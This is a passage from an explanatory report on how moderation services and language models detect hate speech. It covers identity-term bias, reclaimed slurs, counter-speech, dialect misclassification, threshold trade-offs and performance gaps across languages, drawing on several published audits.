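|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Being Jewish is fun | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | −0.02 |
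| Being female is fun | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Being Latinx is fun | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | −0.12 |

Across the full test, names for LGBT people raised scores the most, on every service and with both kinds of sentence. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Names for women and Black people had small effects, and names for Latinos mostly scored lower than "white". Names for Muslims and Jews had their largest effect on Amazon's service, though only in harmless sentences. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

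These results depend a good deal on the choice of counterpart. In the table, the sentences about being Black and being LGBTQIA+ both score 0.31, but only the LGBTQIA+ sentence counts as evidence of bias, because its counterpart, "straight", scores lower than "white", the counterpart for "Black".

The HateXplain swaps are also less reliable than the templates because they can produce posts nobody would write. For example, a post about Muslims persecuting Christians becomes one about Christians persecuting Christians. The test provides almost no evidence about disabled people, because the templates did not include them and only 31 of the HateXplain pairs did.

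A higher score can help a group as well as harm it. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" catches more of the hate that uses the word, but it also blocks more harmless posts and catches no more of the hate that avoids it. This would explain how the researchers found the services both too strict with speech about LGBT people and too lenient with implicit hate against them.

### The words behind the errors

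The team used SHAP, which estimates each word's effect on a score, to analyze ToxiGen and HateXplain messages that each service had misclassified. This took more than a million queries. The words "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians" were among the five that contributed most to false positives from OpenAI's service on ToxiGen. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms.

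The researchers ran this analysis only on errors, not on messages that the services classified correctly. Most ToxiGen statements concern a minority group, so identity terms would be common in any sample of them. The swap test is better evidence that the names themselves change the scores. Together, the two strongly suggest that the services relied on identity terms, though to different degrees.

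Two of the researchers also read a sample of the errors and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Other false positives involved reclaimed slurs.

Among the 1,086 missed messages they read, the main recognisable causes were similar for all five services.

| Reason for the miss | Share of each service's misses |
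|---|---|
| Implicit hate, such as jokes and stereotypes | 19–28% |
| An unfamiliar or indirect name for the target group | 8–15% |
| Positive words that lowered the score | 4–9% |
| Coders thought the message was not hateful | 7–12% |
| Coders were unsure | 12–18% |

Amazon's service had the most trouble with unfamiliar names for groups, including some slurs. HateCheck had found a similar problem in Perspective, which caught 98.6% of sentences like "I hate [group]" but only 66% of hateful sentences with a slur. A filter that depends on identity terms can therefore miss open hate as well as implicit hate, and it will probably do worst for groups whose slurs were rare in its training data.

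Between 19% and 30% of each service's apparent misses were messages that the coders considered harmless or could not judge. The true miss rates on ToxiGen and HateXplain are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones. Doubtful labels could also create or hide differences between groups if they are more common for some groups than others.

### What has happened to the services since

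On 27 October 2025, OpenAI shut down the family of models that the team tested, and it recommends omni-moderation as the replacement, according to its *Deprecations*. Perspective will close at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, may well treat groups differently. The old service had a built-in list of terms, while the new one relies on models unless the customer adds a list, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

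The other two services have changed less. Amazon still documents its toxicity detection in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API*, Google offers a second version of its moderation model but keeps the first as the default, so customers who never chose a version may still be using a model close to the one the team audited. Either company could have updated its model without changing the name.

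In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI warns that its current model may also have "counterfactual bias", meaning that scores may change with the group named. To reduce this bias, OpenAI trained the model on sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which it labeled hateful if the subject was a group and safe if it was a random object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 examples of this kind raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

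That is a large improvement, but the examples may not help with implicit hate. The two versions of each sentence differ only in the subject, so the model learns from them that an insult is hateful when it names a group, but learns nothing about attacks that don't name one. OpenAI reports an overall average precision of 0.79 for its hate category but no results by group, so customers cannot tell whether the new model protects disabled people, for example, any better than the old one.

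Other research also suggests that unequal treatment has continued since the services of 2024. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2025 study by Zangl of toxicity filters on civic platforms, where residents discuss local policy. The filters handled content about minority groups inconsistently, often without explanation. The survey also covers a 2024 study by Dutta that tried to provoke language models into toxic output about 1,266 identity groups and found systematic harm to marginalised ones. Because that study tested what the models write, it is only indirect evidence of how well they would detect other people's hate speech.

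## Legitimate speech that filters block

A filter that looks for particular words also blocks harmless messages, many of them from the people hate speech targets. These people mention their own group, repeat insults they have received, and argue back. Suppose a gay user writes the word "gay" in 5% of their messages and a straight user in 0.2%. A filter that blocks every message containing that word would block the gay user's messages 25 times as often.

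Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that researchers should measure false alarms and misses together because filters' reliance on wording causes both. They cite a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults to be friendly, while a white nationalist can write without swearing.

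### Neutral statements with identity terms

An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, roughly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

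The team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. The differences in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by 29%, and the classifier's overall AUC hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

Later versions of Perspective used this method. Borkan and colleagues found that it reduced but did not remove the bias against words like "gay" and "lesbian". In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) still gave the example of classifiers rating "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". In the 2024 audit of moderation APIs, terms for LGBT people still raised scores on all five services.

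Language models can have the same weakness. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model rated the same sentence 0.88 when it named Black people and 0.69 when it named white people. A corrective prompt brought the two scores within 0.02, but because the prompt had told the model to make them nearly equal, this is poor evidence that the model had become better at recognising harmless sentences.

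A moderator can usually tell that a statement is neutral by reading it, so false alarms on neutral statements are the easiest to correct. The harm also depends on how a site uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay life, but if a site reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, it might publish those comments sooner than others.

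### Reclaimed slurs

Some Black people call their friends by a form of the n-word, and some gay people use slurs about themselves with pride. A filter finds the same words in their posts as in attacks. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

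A moderator would want to know who wrote a post, who it was for and how the author meant it. Even then, members of the group that a word targets may disagree about whether the post is hateful. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, a slur for gay men and a common insult for women. They recruited 21 annotators from the groups concerned, through networks for AI researchers. The annotators said whether a filter should report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not.

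The researchers then compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. The table shows the average gap between the two, where 0 would be a perfect match.

| Word | Author assumed to belong to the group | Author assumed to be an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Slur for gay men | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Insult for women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

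Perspective gives a post the same toxicity score whoever wrote it, and it scores the n-word as if the writer were not Black. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40, and one about getting drunk with friends scored at least 0.74. A remark about smoking 20 cigarettes also scored at least 0.70, because it used British slang for a cigarette that is also a slur.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed. On a yes-or-no version of the question, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.21 for the insult for women, 0.10 for the slur for gay men and about zero for the n-word. One trans interviewee felt that the slur for gay men was not theirs to reclaim. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows that a platform cannot settle these cases just by asking one member of the group.

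### The November 2026 audit of language models

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to compare Perspective with eight systems that could replace it. Four were moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard), and four were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

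Each system had to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. If a system could only flag posts, the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory". They took the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer.

Chance-corrected agreement with that vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. On the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts counted as reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more often than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

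WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so on this test it was no more useful than a blocklist. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, but it also gave many derogatory posts with the insult for women hate scores near zero.

The researchers also gave the systems more information about reclaimed language. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the hate-speech policy. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the model had mainly become more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For n-word posts, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. A platform that added the statement would probably block less friendly use of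 the n-word but also miss more attacks.

The audit is good evidence that several of these systems respond more to the presence of a slur than to how it is used. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the systems serve Black users worst. The systems did best on the insult for women and worst on the n-word, but annotators also agreed most about the insult for women and least about the n-word. If annotators agree no more often than chance would predict, their majority vote is an unreliable standard for judging any system.

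The systems and the annotators also did slightly different tasks. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not mention this. The longer prompt did, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. The language models date from around 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

### Counter-speech that quotes hate

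People who argue against hate speech often quote it, for example by replying that the claim "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes. A filter that relies on particular words may flag the reply as well as the original.

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested several filters on hateful statements and on experts' replies to them.

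| Filter | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, "insult" score | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Judging by the percentages, the team used only about 90 messages of each kind, so small differences mean little. GPT-4 still looks better than Perspective's toxicity score on both measures. Its remaining errors were linked to confusing use with mention. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies where it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction significantly reduced the errors.

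Sabadin and colleagues tested a small guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe, on HateCheck's counter-speech, and it flagged about 65% of the sentences as unsafe. Everyday counter-speech may be harder to recognise than these examples, because people arguing online often leave out quotation marks and do not explain themselves.

To judge a reply correctly, a moderator needs to know what the writer is responding to and whether they reject it. The original post usually makes this clear, but many filters never receive that post.

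### African American English

In 2019, Perspective gave the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the two sentences can mean the same thing.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that classifiers often label inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. A classifier trained on the Davidson dataset did this to 46.3% of them, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users. It also labelled 7.9% of the hateful or offensive tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

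Much of the bias seems to come from the people who labelled the data. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

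The researchers identified the dialect by its typical words, which include swear words and a form of the n-word. Part of the bias against the dialect may therefore come from filters flagging slurs and swearing.

Sabadin and colleagues describe a later study by Sap in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would block more of what Black people write and less of the hate against them.

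Newer systems still misread African American English, though much of the evidence is indirect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used open toxicity model scored text in the dialect 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, and found that they matched human preferences 4% less often on African American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that high-performing emotion classifiers falsely detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect and missed joy more often.

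A moderator who understands the dialect can usually judge these messages without knowing the author's race. Platforms could recruit such moderators and annotators without collecting data about their users.

### What a lower threshold costs

When a filter's threshold is lowered, the additional harmless messages it blocks often come from the targeted group. Sabadin and colleagues measured false alarms and misses for five open systems, using HateCheck's English examples of implicit hate and its harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

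| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences but only 39.3% of the hateful ones. A longer list that included very common words flagged 15 percentage points more of the hateful sentences and 17.5 points more of the harmless ones. The small version of Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial" instead of "unsafe". If a platform blocked both categories, it would block around 80% of these harmless sentences, roughly double the share it would block if it blocked only "unsafe" messages.

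PolyGuard missed almost no hate but flagged most of the harmless sentences. The large version of Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one, so a better model can reduce this trade-off.

These rates are much higher than a platform would see on everyday messages, because the harmless sentences were designed to be difficult. The three guard models were also used outside their intended purpose, which is judging requests to chatbots. Two of the paper's three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, but they did not test its products.

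### Whether to block severe slurs everywhere

Some people would block the worst slurs in every context. Readers often can't tell whether a stranger belongs to the group, and a slur may hurt them whatever the writer meant. A fixed rule also treats everyone alike and prevents hateful users from passing off attacks as jokes between friends. Liartis and colleagues support part of this argument, since they count a slur for gay men as derogatory even when someone uses it to tease a friend about something else, because it still spreads a stereotype.

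Others would judge each use of a slur separately. A blanket block stops victims from quoting the abuse they received, and it treats a group's affectionate speech like an attack on that group. By majority vote, annotators classed about 59% of the posts in Chance and Chang's audit as reclaimed, assuming that the posters belonged to the group. The posts are not a random sample, but they suggest that a block could remove a lot of legitimate speech.

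Blocking every use of a slur is easiest to defend in a fast chat among strangers with no moderator present. In a forum where members know one another, judging each use in context seems better, if someone can review the doubtful cases. Chance and Chang recommend human review when the meaning depends on the speaker, and they want the affected communities to help write the rules.

Platforms also have options between deleting a post and leaving it alone. Twitch's AutoMod holds messages for a moderator to review, including many positive ones that contain sensitive words. Liartis and colleagues propose explaining to users why a term is harmful instead of simply removing the post. Some platforms let each user choose what to hide, but a filter for the n-word would also hide Black people's reclaimed use of it from anyone who turned the filter on.

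### Author identity and conversation context

Knowing the author's identity would help filters judge uses of the n-word, because the annotators' answers depended so much on who the author was. It would not settle every case, since members of a group can use slurs against one another, and they disagree about who may reclaim a word.

Platforms rarely have reliable information about users' identities. They could ask users, but a hateful user could lie. They could also guess from photos, contacts or writing style, but this would require profiling people by race and sexuality. Wrong guesses would silence people, and even a correct guess could expose a gay person who had told nobody. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues oppose predicting identity because it supports surveillance. The likely gain in accuracy seems too small to justify these risks.

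The surrounding conversation is often better evidence. The post above can show that a writer is quoting hate to reject it, and a friendly reply can suggest that a slur was affectionate. Liartis and colleagues argue that tone, target and sentence structure are often enough to recognise reclaimed use. That is probably true of many posts, but one annotator in the IYKYK study found some with so few cues that they could be "nothing or hate speech".

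Sabadin and colleagues warn that a system that processes more of a conversation also analyses more ordinary private speech. In a public thread, the post above a reply is already visible to other readers, but in private messages the same method would require the platform to search people's earlier conversations, most of which contain no hate.

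## Whether language models catch implicit hate

A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled posts may learn little more than which words tend to appear in hateful posts. A large language model's training text also includes history, news and arguments about prejudice, so the model can often identify what a remark implies, such as the stereotype about women behind "Get back in the kitchen". In tests, language models catch far more hate than Twitch's AutoMod, but they also flag many harmless messages. Some models that work well in English barely work in Arabic.

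### How a language model moderates

A platform sends the model a prompt with the platform's rules and the message, and the model returns a verdict. To compare language models with AutoMod, Shukla and colleagues wrote a prompt of roughly 500 words. They told the model to act as a human moderator on Twitch, gave it eleven rules from the site's guidelines and asked it to label the message "hate" or "nothate".

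Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt includes no labelled examples. A platform that changes a rule only has to edit the prompt, whereas it would have to label new posts and retrain an ordinary classifier. Guard models such as Qwen3Guard need less instruction because their developers trained them to give safety verdicts.

Platforms also have practical reasons to use language models. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report on language models and human rights, describes human review as costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful to moderators, who are nonetheless vital for understanding context.

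If a model returns only a yes-or-no verdict, a platform can't lower the threshold or have moderators read the most suspicious posts first. GPT-5.1 returned only verdicts when Tonneau and colleagues tested it on random tweets, so they could measure its precision and detection rate, but not the average precision they used for systems that return scores.

### Seven open models and AutoMod

Shukla and colleagues gave their prompt to seven open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The test sample had 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models detected between 72% and 86% of the hate, while AutoMod detected 24%.

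The models' F1 scores, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, look less impressive because a filter that flagged every message in this sample would score 0.67. By that measure, the weakest model was hardly better than such a filter, and AutoMod, at 0.34, was much worse.

F1 is a poor guide here because it gives so much credit for catching hate. The false positive rate separates the filters better, and it follows from the published figures. When half the messages are hateful, a filter with detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* has

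F1 = 2*d* / (1 + *d* + *f*).

Solving for *f* gives the last column below. The results could be off by a few percentage points because the published figures are rounded.

| Filter | Detection rate | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Model with the lowest F1 | 72% | 0.69 | about 37% |
| Model with the highest detection rate | 86% | 0.78 | about 35% |
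| Model with the highest F1 | 78% | 0.79 | about 20% |
| AutoMod | 24% | 0.34 | about 17% |

The model with the highest F1 caught more than three times as much hate as AutoMod and wrongly flagged only slightly more harmless messages. AutoMod could not have matched this improvement just by flagging more messages. The model with the lowest F1 also caught three times as much hate as AutoMod, but wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless messages.

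The team did not report separate results for the implicit and explicit hate in the sample. But even the model with the lowest detection rate must have caught at least 63% of the hate that AutoMod missed. AutoMod caught 24 of every 100 hateful messages and missed 76. The model caught 72, at most 24 of which AutoMod also caught, so it caught at least 48 of the 76 that AutoMod missed. Since about 90% of AutoMod's misses in the main audit contained no swear words, the models must have caught a good deal of hate without profanity.

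The models' scores may be too high for two reasons. The test sets had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the messages and labels in training. The team had also removed many of the subtlest ToxiGen statements by keeping only those whose label matched a classifier's.

Perhaps 0.7% of ordinary posts are hateful. At that rate, if a model caught 78% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones, fewer than 3% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. The harmless messages in the sample were unusually difficult, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms in everyday chat. Still, these results support using such a model to choose messages for human review, not to delete them automatically.

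### Seven systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) asked whether different systems treat the same sentence the same way, and whether that depends on the group named. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates. Each combines "all" or "some", a name for a group and a hostile phrase such as "are criminals", and most also include a call to exclude or harm the group. Every name appears in the same 7,668 sentences. The full set of about 1.3 million sentences also includes about 380,000 positive and neutral ones.

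The 125 "groups" are names, including more than 30 slurs that each count as a separate group. Most platforms' hate-speech rules don't cover some of the others, such as "Ivy League students", "anti-vaxxers" and "Nazis".

The researchers tested three moderation services (Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's) and four general-purpose language models. They asked each language model to rate each sentence from 1 to 10 and say whether it needed flagging, without defining hate speech. When they first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each model gave nearly the same answers whatever the prompt, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. The wording of the prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreements below.

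The table gives average scores on hateful sentences, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | All names | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.74 | not stated |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58–0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.58–0.71 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
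| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Perspective's average score of 0.51 doesn't mean that it misses half the hate, because average scores are not detection rates. Suppose two systems flag any sentence that scores above 0.40. If the first gives every hateful sentence 0.45, it catches all of them with an average of 0.45. If the second gives half of them 1.0 and the rest 0.1, it catches only half, even though its average is higher, at 0.55.

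A low score may also be correct under a platform's rules. OpenAI's service scored the same attacks at 0.81 when they named Christians and 0.42 when they named "woke people". Most platforms protect religion but not political views, so a platform might want that difference.

#### Scores by category

Fasching and Lelkes also averaged the scores by category. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores within a category spread.

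| Category | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Occupation | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Migration | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Ideology | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Interest groups | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The researchers conclude that the systems recognise hate more readily, and treat it more consistently, when it targets traditionally protected groups. That may be true, but slurs probably explain part of the pattern. Five of the eight names under sexual orientation appear to be slurs, while the names for education groups are mostly neutral, such as "graduate students". High average scores also leave less room for variation. A fairer comparison would use only neutral names, such as "gay people", "blind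 people" and "college students".

The systems agreed most closely on the worst slurs. The standard deviation across the seven systems was 0.12 or less for three slurs, but above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 names. A platform that switches from one system to another may therefore see little change in how it treats the worst slurs and a large change elsewhere.

#### Where each system draws the line

The language models returned both a score and a verdict, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate each model's decision boundary, the score at which it became more likely than not to flag a sentence. If a model applied one standard to everyone, its boundary would be the same for every group.

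The two moderation services that returned verdicts each flagged sentences scoring above a fixed boundary, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's. The language models' boundaries varied by group. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so it would probably flag a sentence about Christians that it scored at 0.45 but not one about Asians with the same score.

Fasching and Lelkes point out that a fixed boundary does not guarantee equal treatment, because the scores may already be biased. A boundary that varies may partly offset differences in scoring. Researchers would need the share of sentences flagged for each group to find out which groups a system protects least.

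Some of the estimated boundaries are also unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's boundary for the most severe slur against Black people was effectively zero, but its average score for those sentences was 1.0, so there were almost no low-scoring sentences to show where it would stop flagging them. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so its high boundary for slurs against Black people may reflect an unusual subset of sentences that it agreed to score.

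#### "Implicit hate" that contains slurs

Fasching and Lelkes use "implicit hate" for positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". The term usually means the reverse, a hostile message without a slur. A blocklist containing the right slurs would catch all of their sentences but almost no implicit hate in the usual sense.

These results still show how a slur affects the score of an otherwise kind sentence. When such sentences contained slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them hate scores between 0.86 and 1.0, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. A filter as strict as Claude would block more reclaimed slurs, but one as lenient as OpenAI's could let through abuse that sounds like praise.

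The dataset includes a few attacks closer to ordinary implicit hate, such as "All [group] don't fit in here" and "All [group] are taking jobs from us". The researchers report no separate scores for these phrases, so the results don't show whether the systems rate insinuations lower than open insults about the same groups.

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1, and Mistral's service scored praise for blind people above its average. It scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored the same praise 0.02. Whether such praise is harmless depends on the platform's rules, so only some of these high scores are clearly mistakes.

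### Sarcasm, metaphor and missing context

Studies published in 2026 test language models on more realistic implicit hate, but they mostly use models from 2023 to 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current systems may have lower error rates than those reported below.

In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods detected 42% to 59% of implicit hate across six target groups. A system that also consulted agents representing the communities concerned detected 75% on average. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless messages it judged correctly, was 86%, which implies that it judged about 97% of the harmless messages correctly. Consulting the agents therefore seems to have helped the system recognise hate, rather than just making it flag more messages. The system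 still missed stereotypes that depended on broader social and political knowledge.

Language models do not always beat smaller classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus after giving it five labelled examples. They also tested AmpleHate, a small classifier designed to connect a message with its target, after training it on 800 examples.

| Method | Accuracy on SBIC | Accuracy on the Implicit Hate Corpus |
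|---|---|---|
| AmpleHate | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.4% | 64.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' combined system | 82.3% | 69.6% |

The combined system uses a language model only for the harder messages. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it correctly classified 81% of messages that contained a clue to a person or event, but only 68% of those whose meaning depended on missing context. Some of these errors may be due to doubtful labels, since people also disagree about such messages.

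Sarcasm remains difficult to detect because it often uses friendly words. The system misjudged "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which Wang and colleagues label as an allusion to persecution. They suspect that "enjoy" and "facilities" led the model to infer a harmless situation. It also missed a Chinese comment suggesting that a woman had won promotion through her way of "communicating" with male bosses. Positive words also misled the moderation services of 2024, so this weakness affects more than one kind of system.

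Metaphor also remains a problem, and the errors now go both ways. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian posts, found that GPT-5 wrongly flagged neutral metaphors as hate.

GPT-5 also missed a disproportionate amount of implicit hate in Persian. Only 7% of the hateful posts in the dataset were implicit, but they made up about 22% of those GPT-5 missed. If the test posts had the same mix as the whole dataset, GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely to miss an implicit attack as an explicit one. Implicit posts made up 31% of the hateful posts missed by a version of Llama 3 trained on the dataset, so under the same assumption it was about six times as likely to miss an implicit attack.

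Even a more capable model cannot recover a conversation that is missing from its input. Wang and colleagues' system infers the missing background from the comment itself, so the inference may be wrong. Giving the model the preceding messages seems safer. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests that conversational context helped on posts from Gab and Reddit, where the open model gpt-oss-20b reached an accuracy of 91.9%. But the same model reached 93.2% on posts from the forum Stormfront, which the study describes as explicit, so explicit language rather than context could explain the good results on both. The best test would compare a model's accuracy on the same replies with and without the preceding messages.

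### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues also ran their test of implicit hate and harmless look-alikes in ten languages besides English, using short sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The table shows results for the two larger guard models in six of the eleven languages.

| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: implicit hate missed | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
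|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

In Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it, Qwen3Guard flagged about 23% of hateful sentences and 20% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. PolyGuard has lower miss rates only because it flags so much. In the same Hindi test, it flagged 60% of hateful sentences and 57% of harmless ones.

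Changing the threshold would not solve this. PolyGuard's AUC was 87% in English, but 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, little better than the 50% of random scoring. Individual native speakers labelled the same sentences with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so people could understand the sentences without any surrounding conversation.

Larger models helped most in languages where the small one already had some ability. Average AUC rose from 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for the large one in nine languages, but by only four percentage points in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. Both Arabic and Hindi were among the 17 languages in PolyGuard's training data, so a model that nominally supports a language may still be unable to moderate it.

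These models are specialised for judging requests to chatbots, and the strongest general-purpose models may read Arabic and Hindi much better. But other research has found similar gaps. Sabadin and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test suite for Southeast Asian languages, on which models were least accurate in Tagalog and persistently had trouble with implicit hate. They also cite a 2025 study in 28 languages that found language models had trouble recognising microaggressions and subtle bias.

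Models trained for one language can also do poorly on implicit hate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested BanglaBERT, a classifier built on a Bangla language model. Its F1 score fell from 91.4% on standard datasets to 75.3% on newly collected posts, and to 63.4% on implicit hate with sarcasm and emojis. The new test set contained only about 200 posts, so the last figure is rough. BanglaBERT learns from labelled posts rather than following a written policy, so this is only indirect evidence about language models that follow one.

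In the Bangla study, removing emojis before classification lowered the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.63, while processing that kept their meaning improved detection of implicit hate by up to 12%. A laughing emoji may be the only sign that a compliment is sarcastic, so keeping the meaning of emojis could help any text-based system.

### Harmless messages about minorities

Models that understand more of the language still flag harmless messages about minorities. In Sabadin and colleagues' study, the large Qwen3Guard flagged 20% to 31% of the harmless sentences in each language, and PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69%. Many of these sentences named a minority group or argued against hate. The rates would be lower in ordinary conversation, but people who often discuss prejudice would encounter these errors more than others.

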